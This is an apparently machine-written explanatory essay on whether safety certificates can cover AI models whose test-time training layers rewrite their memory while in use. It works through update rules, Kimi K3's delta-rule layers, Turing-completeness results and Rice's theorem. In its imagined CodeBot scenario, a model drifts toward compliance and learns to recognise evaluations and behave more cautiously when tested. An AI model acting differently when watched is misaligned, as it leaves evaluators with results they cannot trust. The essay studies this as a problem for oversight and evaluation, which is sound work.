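# Can a meta-learned fixed update rule make inference-time learning certifiable?

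## Background: models that learn while they run, and what a safety certificate claims

Test-time training lets part of a neural network keep learning while the network is in use. Developers of most neural networks adjust millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, then keep the weights fixed during use. A test-time training layer (TTT layer) adjusts one part of the network step by step as the network reads a document or conversation, and the adjusted part serves as memory.

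The steps follow a rule that researchers call meta-learned because earlier training shaped it. After release, the rule stays fixed while the contents of the memory change. Someone who evaluates such a system before release therefore sees the same rule that will run when people use it, but the memory's contents will be different by then.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

A developer usually trains a language model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen model and then deploys it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out this order and emphasizes the freezing step, which is easy to overlook. Developers do change their models after release, but in separate rounds of collecting feedback, training a new version, evaluating it and releasing it. Between rounds, people's use of the model does not change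 its weights.

This is why a report from a government safety institute can describe the product on the market. The institute tests the same weights that the public later uses. The tests may still be too few or badly chosen, since nobody can try every prompt.

The essay describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, first with frozen weights and then with weights that change as it is used. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If its weights are frozen, those findings hold until the next version is released. In the other case, the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Security researchers discuss exploits with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploitation than the capability tests recorded. Users object to refusals, often with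 a legitimate purpose, and updates that favour satisfied users gradually make CodeBot more willing to comply. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously in response. None of these changes requires an attacker. The three stories are thought experiments, so they show how an evaluation could become outdated but not how quickly.

Retesting the system periodically helps only in part, because a model that learns from its inputs also learns from the tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also points out a practical obstacle: an evaluator can build an artificial memory as large as the one months of use would leave, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that real use creates. The essay also distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates. Unbounded updates can move the system arbitrarily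 far from the version that evaluators examined, and the old results then lose most of their value.

The Oxford essay is about changes that accumulate from one user to the next. According to the essay, this kind of learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models as of January 2026. A TTT layer usually learns over a much shorter span.

### Fast weights, slow weights and two loops

A system with a TTT layer has two sets of weights. The slow weights are ordinary weights, fixed after training. The layer updates the fast weights as it processes input, and their values at a given moment make up the memory state.

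Suppose the system is reading a contract that defines "the Supplier" on page 2 as a particular firm. The layer takes a small learning step, which changes the fast weights so that the cue "Supplier" retrieves something closer to the firm's name. On page 40, the network can recover the name from the fast weights. This learning on the incoming text is the inner loop, and the quantity it reduces (here, the error in recalling the firm) is the inner loss. The slow weights determine what serves as a cue, what the layer stores with it, how strongly it writes, and, in many designs, how quickly older contents fade.

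The slow weights got their values in the outer loop, the earlier training that shaped how the inner loop learns. The outer loop runs over very many texts and adjusts the slow weights so that the memories the inner loop writes are useful later in the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a design called TTT-E2E that does this directly. Its training traces the final error back through many successive memory updates to measure how a different slow weight would have changed the whole series of updates.

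Once the outer loop has finished, the update rule is fixed. It maps the current memory state and the next input to the next memory state, and it includes every slow weight used in that map. Except for its equations, the next section requires little more than the idea of a constant rule and a changing state.

How long the state lasts is a separate choice. Reset memory returns to its starting values when a session ends, so the state depends only on the fixed weights and the inputs from that session. Persistent memory carries over to the next session, so its state can depend on inputs from any number of earlier sessions. If several users share persistent memory, one person's inputs affect the system another person uses.

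### Three levels of continual learning

Researchers use "continual learning" for any adaptation after release, which covers much more than TTT layers. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels. At the first level, a system accumulates information during a single session, as a chatbot does with the conversation so far, and keeps none of it afterwards. At the second, it writes to an external store, such as a file of notes, which it can read in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. At the third, experience changes the parameters themselves, and the changes persist across sessions. One system can combine these levels. The paper's broader proposal, that evaluators should study how behaviour develops over a whole course of experience, applies to all three.

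They list test-time training under the third level, which is right for a system that saves its adapted weights. The usual TTT layer fits only half of the description. It changes parameters, as at the third level, but discards the changes when the session ends, as at the first. This mismatch arises because the third level combines what changes with how long the change lasts.

The difference affects how easily one can undo a bad change. The Oxford essay compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, whereas a harmful document in an external store can simply be deleted. With reset memory, the fast weights are about as easy to clear as the document. This is less reassuring when a session is very long, because the system acts on the altered weights until it ends.

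Sheffield and colleagues make their own distinction, based on when the weights change. They treat weight changes within a single run of the model as part of the AI system's computation, and training between runs as something the company does to the system from outside. On this view, the inner loop of a TTT layer is part of the system being evaluated, even if all its weight changes are soon discarded.

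### Layers of this kind in current models

Layers with a fixed learning rule already run in large models that anyone can download. The clearest case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Sheffield and colleagues say it uses Gated DeltaNets. A DeltaNet is a layer whose memory is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns cues into stored contents. Under its update rule, called the delta rule, the layer looks up what the matrix returns for the current cue, compares this with what it should return, and corrects the matrix in proportion to the error. "Gated" means that the layer also controls how fast old contents fade.

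Moonshot's own account confirms that Redwood has the family right, though K3 runs a variant of DeltaNet. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), does not use the word DeltaNet and describes the model as built on "Kimi Delta Attention". The Kimi Team's earlier technical report, *Kimi Linear*, presents that layer as an extension of Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained gating. Moonshot AI's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 93 attention layers, of which 69 are Kimi Delta Attention and 24 are a form of ordinary attention that keeps a growing record of the text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same split from the released configuration. About three quarters of the attention layers in this 2.8-trillion-parameter model therefore keep a memory that they rewrite as they process text.

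Whether these count as TTT layers depends partly on the definition. Sheffield and colleagues treat DeltaNets and test-time training separately, and they worry more about the second. They measure the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. A DeltaNet lengthens this chain only moderately, because a fairly shallow parallel calculation could produce the same result. The designs they classify as test-time training use backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, many times during a single run. But if a TTT layer is one whose memory is a small model that takes a learning step on each input, a delta-rule layer qualifies, with a single matrix as its small model. It is the simplest such layer, and a result about it may not carry over to layers whose memory is a multi-layer model.

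The memory is sizeable in absolute terms, at roughly 108 million numbers per request. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an engineering post about adapting its serving software to the model, reports that each head (one of the parallel units in a layer) holds a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The total follows from the 96 heads and 69 layers listed on Moonshot's model card. The server overwrites these numbers in place at every token (the word or piece of a word that a model reads at one step), and nobody can recover an earlier state by running the updates backwards.

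K3's memory is of the reset kind, but a memory state can outlive the request that produced it. The server saves occasional snapshots of the state, and when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, it restores the snapshot instead of reading that text again. The restored state reflects only the opening text that both requests share, so it should carry over nothing private to the old session. However, the same machinery could load a saved state into an unrelated session, which would make the memory persistent without any change to the layer. Whether memory is reset or persistent therefore depends largely on the serving software.

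States can also move between models. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on smaller systems, copying the memory from one generation of a model to another of the same shape with a mathematical correction. The receiving model kept its normal quality in both directions, except that in one direction it inherited refusals. The paper names the Qwen3.8 family, which also has Gated DeltaNet layers, as a candidate, but does not establish that the method works on the largest models.

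### What a certificate is

A certificate here consists of a stated property, the conditions under which it is claimed to hold, and the proof or test evidence for it. For example, a garage might certify that a car stops within a given distance (the property) on a dry road with its current brakes (the conditions), because a mechanic measured the braking (the evidence). If the owner fits different brakes a week later, the measurement is still correct for the old brakes, but the certificate no longer applies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly compares continual learning to a car that passes its driving test and then rebuilds its own engine.

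Evaluators of a frozen model hardly need to state that a certificate applies only "with these weights", because the weights don't change. A model with fast weights stops meeting that condition at its first update, so a useful certificate has to cover something other than one fixed set of weights. A rule-level certificate is a claim about the update rule, for example that no single input can change the memory state by more than a fixed amount. A state-level certificate is a claim about the memory states the system may occupy, for example that it will not write malware on request in any of them.

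The evidence can be a proof, which covers every case that meets its conditions, or a set of tests, which covers the cases tried and lends some support to the rest. Either way, it has to concern the rule that actually runs. LMSYS describes how its engineers sped up K3 by letting the server draft several tokens ahead and then rebuild the memory state from the tokens the model accepted. An early version recomputed the gate, one quantity in the update, by a slightly different formula, so a certificate for the rule on paper would not have covered it. Every output looked correct while the memory state drifted from its correct value. The engineers fixed this by reusing the original gate values, and the rebuilt state now matches the standard one bit for bit.

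Can evidence about a fixed update rule, gathered once before release, support a safety claim about a system whose memory states nobody has yet seen?

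## What stays fixed and what changes in a test-time training layer

We need to know what an update rule contains before we can judge what evidence about it could establish. Papers usually print the rule as a single line, but it also includes the slow weights, and designers differ on which numbers should stay fixed.

### One token's path through the layer

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the form of the TTT layer that most later designs build on. Earlier parts of the network turn the token at step t into a vector, or list of numbers, xₜ. The layer multiplies xₜ by three matrices, called projections, to get a key vector kₜ, a value vector vₜ and a query vector qₜ. It stores the value in its memory with the key as the cue, and uses the query as the cue for reading that memory.

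The memory is a small model f, and its weights W are the fast weights. Given a key, f predicts a value. The inner loss is the squared distance between the predicted value and the actual one:

ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

The layer computes the gradient of this loss, written ∇ℓ, which is the direction in which a change to W would increase the loss fastest. It then moves W a short way in the opposite direction. The step size ηₜ sets the distance:

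Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Finally, the layer reads the updated memory with the query. It passes the result, zₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ), to the next part of the network and starts the next token from Wₜ.

Only W changes in this sequence. The three projections, the starting state W₀ and the parameters that compute the step size stay fixed. Many designs add a forgetting gate, which shrinks old contents, and its parameters also stay fixed. So does everything outside the layer, such as the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the weights of the ordinary attention layers. The same division holds when researchers add a TTT layer to an existing model. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) describes this for a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Only a two-layer inner network changes, while the whole original network and the new layer's projections, normalisation and gates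 stay fixed.

A fixed gate can still give a different step size at each token. Sun and colleagues compute the step size as η_base · σ(θ · xₜ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and θ is a learned vector that is the same for every token.

The vector xₜ can also differ between occurrences of the same word. Large models stack many of these layers, and the tenth layer's input depends on what the nine below it hold in memory. "Supplier" may therefore have one key on page 2 of the contract and another on page 40, although the projection has not changed. Only the network as a whole has a single fixed map from one state to the next, and that state must include the fast weights of every layer and whatever record of the text the attention layers keep.

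### Two tokens in two orders

With a memory of just two numbers, the update is easy to follow by hand. Let the memory be s = (s₁, s₂), and let it answer a key k with the product s·k = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂. This is the delta rule from the previous section in its smallest form. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, show that the delta rule is a gradient step on half the squared recall error. For this small memory, the step is

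s becomes s − b(s·k − v)k

where b, the writing strength, plays the part of the step size. Take b = 0.5 and start from s = (0, 0). Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value 1. Token B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 0.

Suppose A comes first. The empty memory returns 0 for A's key, which is 1 too low, so the update adds half of the key and gives s = (0.5, 0). The memory then returns 0.3 for B's key, but B's value is 0, so the update subtracts 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.09, 0.12) and gives s = (0.41, −0.12). The query (1, 0) now returns 0.41.

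If B comes first, the empty memory already returns the correct value, 0, for B's key, so the update changes nothing. A then writes (0.5, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 0.5. The same rule and inputs therefore leave a different memory than when A comes first.

The order matters because the keys overlap. Correcting the answer to B's key erases part of what A stored. If the keys were perpendicular, neither write would affect the other, and both orders would produce the same memory. But a memory can hold only as many mutually perpendicular keys as each key has dimensions, and Yang and colleagues point out that collisions become inevitable once a sequence is longer than that. Each head of Kimi K3 holds a 128-by-128 memory, so its limit is 128 keys, while documents run to thousands of tokens.

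Many designs also update in chunks, which changes the result again. If A and B fall into the same chunk, the layer computes both gradients from the state at the start of the chunk. Here that state is (0, 0), so A contributes (0.5, 0), B contributes nothing, and the memory ends at (0.5, 0) in either order. Designers use chunks because steps that depend on each other cannot run in parallel. *Select-TTT* (2026) calls the token-by-token version a severe bottleneck on current hardware, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between expressive power and speed.

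Chunk size has a large effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a model with 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues compared taking all gradients over a 2,048-token text from the starting state with taking them in chunks of 16 tokens. The smaller chunks reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single change they tested. Smaller chunks do not always help, even though each gradient then reflects a more recent memory. In *TNT*, Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) trained a 550-million-parameter model with chunks of 64 tokens, and at inference it predicted best with chunks of the same size because the slow weights had adapted to it.

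An operator who changes the chunk size to suit different hardware has therefore changed the update rule, although every weight is the same. This is not true of every system that has a chunk size. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that the chunk size in Gated DeltaNet affects only how efficiently the hardware runs, not the output. An evaluator would have to find out whether a system's chunk size affects its output before deciding whether a certificate depends on it.

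### How the outer loop shapes the updates

The outer loop sets the slow weights by tracing the network's error on training texts back to them. A slow weight can affect the error through how the layer reads its memory and through every earlier write that produced that memory. Each write contains a gradient, so tracing the error back through it means taking a gradient of a gradient.

The two-token example is small enough to do this by hand. Leave b unspecified and process A, then B. The query (1, 0) then returns

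r = b − 0.36b²

where the first term is what A wrote and the second is what B's correction removed. Suppose the text later needs the answer 1. At b = 0.5 the memory returns only 0.41. The slope of r is 1 − 0.72b, or 0.64 at this point, so raising b by 0.01 would raise the answer by about 0.0064. The outer loop would increase b slightly. It would also adjust the key projection. If c is the overlap between the two keys, the answer is b − b²c², which rises as c falls, so training pushes the keys apart. Real training makes such adjustments to all the slow weights at once, over a very large number of texts.

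According to *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the outer loop in large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) trains the projections, the starting state, and the small predictors that set coefficients such as step sizes.

By training the projections, the outer loop also determines what the inner loop is optimized to store. Sun and colleagues describe this as choosing one learning task from a family. The designer sets the general form of the inner loss, which defines the family, and outer-loop training selects the task.

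Tandon and colleagues tested how much this preparation matters. They removed the attention layers from a Transformer, so that it could predict each token only from the one before, and then updated its weights by gradient steps on the text it was reading. These steps hardly helped when they had trained the starting weights in the ordinary way, as if no updates would follow. But when they had trained the starting weights through the updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. The two versions had the same architecture and update formula, and differed only in the learned values of W₀.

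Some designs avoid the computation needed to backpropagate through the inner steps. *LARC* (2026), a method for adding learning to frozen models, takes two inner steps, computes the gradient of the outer loss at the adapted weights, and applies it directly to the slow weights. The outer update therefore reflects the weights the inner steps reached, but not how changing the slow weights would have changed those steps.

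### Designs that draw the line in different places

Sun and colleagues tried a single matrix (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP) as the memory. Three later designs change either how the memory updates or what it learns. Yang and colleagues added a forgetting gate to the delta rule. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Tandon and colleagues' design, TTT-E2E, changes the inner loss.

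| Design | What changes during use | Form of the update | What the inner loop learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | one matrix | gradient step per chunk of 16 tokens | the value, from the key |
| TTT-MLP | a two-layer network | the same | the value, from the key |
| Gated delta rule | one matrix S | S becomes αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | the value, from the key |
| Titans | a network M and a momentum term G | G becomes ηG − θ∇ℓ, then M becomes (1 − α)M + G | the value, from the key |
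| TTT-E2E | one MLP in each of the last quarter of the network's blocks | gradient step per chunk of about 1,000 tokens | the next token of the text |

In the gated delta rule, α is the fraction of the old memory that the layer keeps, β is the writing strength, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The learned parts of the layer compute new values of α and β for each token. In the two-token example, keeping 90% of the memory at each step would reduce the answer after A and B from 0.41 to 0.37. An α near zero clears nearly all of the old memory, which is useful when the text changes subject.

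The gate reduced retrieval accuracy in a test by Yang and colleagues, in which models of 1.3 billion parameters had to retrieve a pass-key hidden in 8,000 tokens of text. The plain delta rule succeeded 98.8% of the time and the gated version 91.8%. Mamba2, which fades all its contents together and has no targeted correction, succeeded 30.4% of the time.

Momentum can reverse the effect of order. Suppose half of each step carries over and nothing fades. A writes (0.5, 0) as before. When B arrives, its correction of (−0.09, −0.12) combines with half of A's step, (0.25, 0), and the memory ends at (0.66, −0.12). The query (1, 0) now returns 0.66, more than the 0.5 it returns when B comes first, because the layer is still applying part of A's step when it processes B. Titans therefore has a memory state with two parts, M and G. If software saved M at the end of a session and restored it without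 G, the memory would evolve differently from then on.

Titans also has what Behrouz and colleagues call "persistent memory", a set of learned vectors placed at the start of the input. These vectors are slow weights, which never change during use. The term does not refer here to a state that carries over between sessions.

TTT-E2E makes the largest change. It learns from next-token prediction instead of a separate recall task, and it needs no key or value projections for its memory. The network compares its prediction with the token that follows and traces the error back from its final output into the MLPs that it updates. An MLP is a stack of simple layers that processes each token separately, and every Transformer block has one. Every prediction passes through the whole network, so almost every fixed weight affects the update.

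Tandon and colleagues froze the embeddings, normalisation and attention layers because updating them during use had made the outer loop unstable. They chose to update the last quarter of the blocks after experimenting with a 24-block model. It made poor use of long texts when only 1 or 3 blocks were updated, while updating 12 worked about as well as updating 6. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect pre-training knowledge from being overwritten. These choices also limit what inputs can change, but they were made to keep training stable, limit computation and reduce forgetting, not to help an evaluator.

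In the same design, once the model has generated enough tokens to fill a chunk, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the updated weights. Its earlier outputs then affect later ones through the fast weights as well as through the visible text. The memory retains the general meaning of a text much better than its details. Given 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E retrieved a hidden pass-key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

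Newer variants change other parts of the layer. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) stores each value under the previous token's key, so that the memory learns what tends to come next. The layer must therefore carry the previous key forward along with the fast weights. In TNT, several local memories reset to a learned starting state at fixed intervals within a text, while a global memory continues from one large chunk to the next. TNT also keeps a running sum over past keys, which it uses to adjust the query before reading. This sum is part of the memory state, like the fast weights, because it depends on the input and affects the output, even though no gradient step produces it.

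### A short formula and a great many learned numbers

Each update in the table can be written on one line, but it depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. In Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model, 88 million numbers change during use, and most of the remaining 670 million or so help determine how they change. Kimi K3 has roughly 26,000 fixed numbers for each one that changes, although not all of them affect every update.

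Two models can share an update formula and still store very different things. One might write a certain phrase with a strength of 0.9 and the other with 0.01, because their gates contain different numbers. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) exploits this without changing the update formulas of LaCT, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 (another model with delta-rule updates). In a later stage of training, it adds questions whose answers depend on the memory, and the resulting gradients adjust the slow weights so that the models form more useful memories. This changes the update rule, which depends on the slow weights as well as the formula.

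A certificate based on a proof that uses only the form of the equation would hold both before and after such training. A certificate based on a test would apply only to the numbers in place when the evaluator ran the test.

The published formula can also omit parts of the rule other than the weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices under-specified, which made its results hard to reproduce. To certify a Titans model, an evaluator would need its software and settings as well as its weights.

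### Layers that modify their own update rule

In the designs above, the key projection stays fixed while the model reads a document. The self-modifying layer in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key projection, the value projection, the step-size gate and the forgetting gate with four small memories that change as the model reads, alongside the main memory that stores content. Each memory also takes the current value vₜ as input and outputs its own target, which it should learn to return for the current key.

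*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an image model in which all five memories are matrices or vectors. In a simplified version, each memory is a single number. The key memory is 1, the value memory is 0.5, and two of the other memories currently give a step size of 0.4 and a retention of 0.9. An input of 1 then gets the key k = 1 and the value v = 0.5. The update multiplies every memory by the same factor, which is the retention minus the step size times (2k − v)k, or 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the same input arrives again, its key is 0.3 and its value is 0.15. The update has therefore changed the key and value that the model computes from the same input, as well as what the memory contains.

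The layer still has fixed parts, including the formula for updating the memories, the starting value of each memory, and the functions that turn the gate memories' outputs into a step size and a retention. The query projection is also fixed, and Behrouz and colleagues describe it as the only projection that does not adapt. If we treat all five memories as one state, a fixed map takes that state and the next input to the next state. The layer therefore has a fixed update rule, as this report defines the term.

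However, self-modification changes what an evaluator can claim about the rule. An evaluator can read from an ordinary TTT layer's weights how strongly it will write a given vector xₜ, but in a self-modifying layer that strength depends on everything the model has read so far, so a claim about it has to be a claim about memory states.

The feedback can also make the memory grow without limit. With a step size of 2 in the same example, the factor is 0.9 − 2 × 1.5 = −2.1, so every memory more than doubles in size and changes sign. Larger memories then produce larger keys, which make the next update larger still. Peng and colleagues found the unrestricted update unstable in their image model. They limited the step size and proved that this prevents the memory from growing in this way.

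In the simplified version, each step multiplies all five memories by the same factor, which is a single matrix when full-size matrices are used. Each memory therefore always equals its learned starting value times a matrix shared by all five, so the memories cannot change independently. This argument does not apply to the original design, which uses two-layer networks as memories.

*Nested Learning* also describes a full architecture, Hope, which passes the output of the self-modifying layer through a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. Behrouz and colleagues applied the chain to existing Llama 3 models by making their MLPs, which are normally fixed after training, adapt during use. In one variant, a slower block learns the starting state of a faster one, so even W₀ can change. The paper treats pre-training as the slowest level of learning, which developers usually stop before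 release. If developers let it continue on new data, only the update formulas and their schedule would stay fixed.

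## The argument for certifying the rule, and what being fixed does and does not imply

Even a layer whose projections change as it processes input has a fixed update rule, as long as everything that changes is counted as state. One could therefore try to certify the rule instead of the individual states. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, uses the term "assurance renewal" for determining whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. A TTT layer would not need assurance renewal if a certificate for the rule covered every memory state in advance.

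### The argument in three steps

1. The update rule, including every slow weight it uses, does not change after release.
2. The starting state, the rule and the inputs together determine every later memory state.
3. A property that someone has proved of the rule for all inputs therefore holds in every memory state that the system reaches.

This wording is a reconstruction, because the closest published statements contain only parts of the argument. The oldest is from Alan Turing (1950), who asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that these rules are "quite time-invariant" and that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily. But he added that the machine's teacher will often know very little about what happens inside it, so he did not treat fixed rules as a guarantee of transparency.

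Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of querying a model before an update can establish that it will stay aligned afterwards. In a two-page version of the paper, they conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update, but they do not argue that examining the rule alone would be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive update rules, which shrink differences between memory states, as one way to make continually learning systems easier to evaluate.

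Fuller defences of certifying updates exist for other kinds of system. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a "verification-preserving model update", which takes a model and its safety proof and produces a new model with a new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines a safe update mechanism as one that, whatever dataset it receives, keeps a chosen safety measure within a limit δ on average over a fixed distribution of test data. A mechanism that never changes the model meets this definition if the original model is within the limit. In both papers, the guarantee comes from a proof about what updates do, which goes beyond showing that the update procedure is fixed.

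The third step of the argument is an induction. Evaluators show that the starting state has the property, and that if any state has it, the next state will too, whatever the input. Take a memory of one number s, which starts at 0 and updates by

s becomes (1 − b)s + bv

where b lies between 0 and 1, and the value v lies between −1 and 1. The new s always lies between the old s and v, so it never leaves the range from −1 to 1. This holds after a million tokens of any text, and nobody has to look at the text or the states.

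The same induction is much harder for the property "refuses to write malware". Evaluators would have to show that if the system refuses now, it will still refuse after any next token. The update formula contains no term for malware, so the proof would have to account for all the slow weights and how the rest of the network uses the memory. The induction may also fail for a safe system, because it must hold for every state that has the property, including states that no input can produce, and one of those may lead to an unsafe state.

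### One fixed function from input sequences to outputs

A defender of the argument can describe the system without the changing memory. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two descriptions of the same recurrent network, which is a network that carries a hidden state from one input to the next. One is a function from the current state and input to the next state, and the other is a function from the whole input sequence to an output.

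In the two-token example from the previous section, we can say that the two orders left different memories. We can also say that one fixed function gives 0.41 for the sequence A, B, query and 0.5 for the sequence B, A, query. In the second description, only the input differs between the two cases.

An ordinary transformer fits the same description. Its output depends on all the text in its context, yet evaluators call it frozen because the function from text to output stays the same. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) recounts a proof that some fast-weight layers, those that write to memory by adding products of keys and values, are equivalent to linear transformers, which use a simplified form of attention. The defender argues that if evaluators can assess a transformer with a long prompt, they should be able to assess a TTT layer too. They can include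 the updates in a test by sending the system a long text before the question.

This is a good reply to the worry that learning during use puts a system beyond evaluation in principle. It works best when memory resets, so that every session starts from the same state. With persistent memory, the input sequence begins at release and includes every session since, possibly from many users. The function is still fixed, but no evaluator can test sequences that long before release.

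However, a certificate for all inputs has to cover all input sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of only 20 tokens. Each sequence produces its own memory trajectory, so the certificate still has to cover the trajectories it was supposed to let evaluators ignore. Evaluators of frozen transformers face the same number of sequences, and they report only how the model behaved on the prompts they tried. The comparison with a transformer therefore supports testing a TTT layer in the usual way, but it doesn't prove that a property holds in every state.

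### A fixed rule that can run any program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an endless tape where it reads and writes symbols. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, so its state can encode any program even though its table is a fixed rule. Someone who has checked the table knows how the machine will read, write and move at each step, but not what the program on the tape will do.

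A neural network with fixed weights can work in the same way. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units' previous values and any input, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

The network stores the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the reading position. Each number q works as a stack, a list of symbols in which only the top one can be read or removed. An empty stack is 0. To put a symbol I (0 or 1) on top, the network replaces q with q/4 + I/2 + 1/4. Adding a 1 to an empty stack gives 0.75, and adding a 0 on top of that gives 0.4375. To read the top symbol, the network clips 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1. Here 4q − 2 is −0.25, which is clipped to 0,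 the symbol just added. To remove this 0, the network computes 4q − 1, which gives 0.75 again. A single number can therefore hold a list of any length, if it has enough digits.

Kilian and Siegelmann (1993) note in *On the Power of Sigmoid Neural Networks* that a network with a single choice of weights can simulate any Turing machine, given the right initial state. In one version of Siegelmann and Sontag's network, only one number in that initial state differs from zero, so a universal network needs only one changeable number to receive a new program. A large share of fixed numbers is therefore no evidence that a system's behaviour is mostly fixed, even in Kimi K3, where fixed numbers vastly outnumber changing ones.

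TTT layers are not built to be universal machines, and the simplest ones are much weaker. According to the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), layers with a diagonal update, which rescales each memory component separately, fail at tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. DeltaNet layers can handle such tasks, but they are still far from running arbitrary programs.

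A model that writes text and then reads it back can do more. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one finite transformer that can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt. The prompt lists a program's instructions, and the transformer carries them out, writing down each step so that it can work out from its own text where the program has got to. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited text and a transformer designed for the purpose, so it does not show how easily a prompt could program a trained model.

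The transformer in this proof also stays the same for every input length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) distinguishes such results from weaker ones that use a different transformer for each length. A network that had to be replaced for longer inputs would not be an example of a fixed rule, but Qiu and colleagues' transformer is one, and it has no fast weights. This supports the defender's comparison with transformers but also shows that a frozen model can already have an unlimited range of programs in its context.

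Having a fixed rule also doesn't separate certifiable systems from others, because any computer system that changes itself has one if we count whatever changes as state and whatever remains as the rule. For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users, the fixed rule is the training program that changes its weights. If a fixed rule were enough for a lasting certificate, CodeBot's original evaluation would not become outdated.

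### Rice's theorem

The universal machine shows that certifying the rule may not establish what the states do. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for establishing it. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

The proof for one property shows how the general proof works. Suppose an algorithm could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints a forbidden sentence. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and, if P finishes, prints the sentence. The new program prints the sentence exactly when P finishes. The algorithm could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

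Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns only what a program does, and that properties of its description, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable. A technician can check whether a TTT layer's rule is unchanged by comparing files, because that is a question about its description, but whether the system ever writes malware is a question about its behaviour.

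The other limit of Rice's theorem is that it rules out only a single algorithm that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular program. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops never prints anything else. The theorem therefore allows a certificate for a particular TTT layer, but the certificate has to use something specific about that layer.

Bollig similarly proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a standard kind, whether some input string makes the network's output reach one half. This is closer to the question an evaluator would ask, because if the output is a score for harmful behaviour, it amounts to whether some input stream can lead the system to misbehave. He expects most other worthwhile verification questions about recurrent networks to be undecidable too, so he recommends looking for restrictions under which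 they can be answered.

### Finite memory makes the question decidable but not easy

All these impossibility results depend on unlimited memory, either an endless tape or numbers with any number of digits, which real systems don't have. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 symbols. They note that it is undecidable whether a unit in their network ever takes the value 0, but that this becomes decidable if each unit can only be on or off, because the network then has finitely many states.

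With finitely many states, a simple procedure can always check the model's behaviour in every state it can reach. It starts from the initial state, applies every possible token, and records each new state, then repeats this from every new state until no more appear. For a model that also has ordinary attention layers, such as Kimi K3, this requires a limit on the length of the text, because the record those layers keep grows with the text.

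But K3's fast weights alone contain about 108 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they have about 2 to the power of 1.7 billion possible settings. Inputs may reach only a tiny fraction of these, but that could still be far too many to check.

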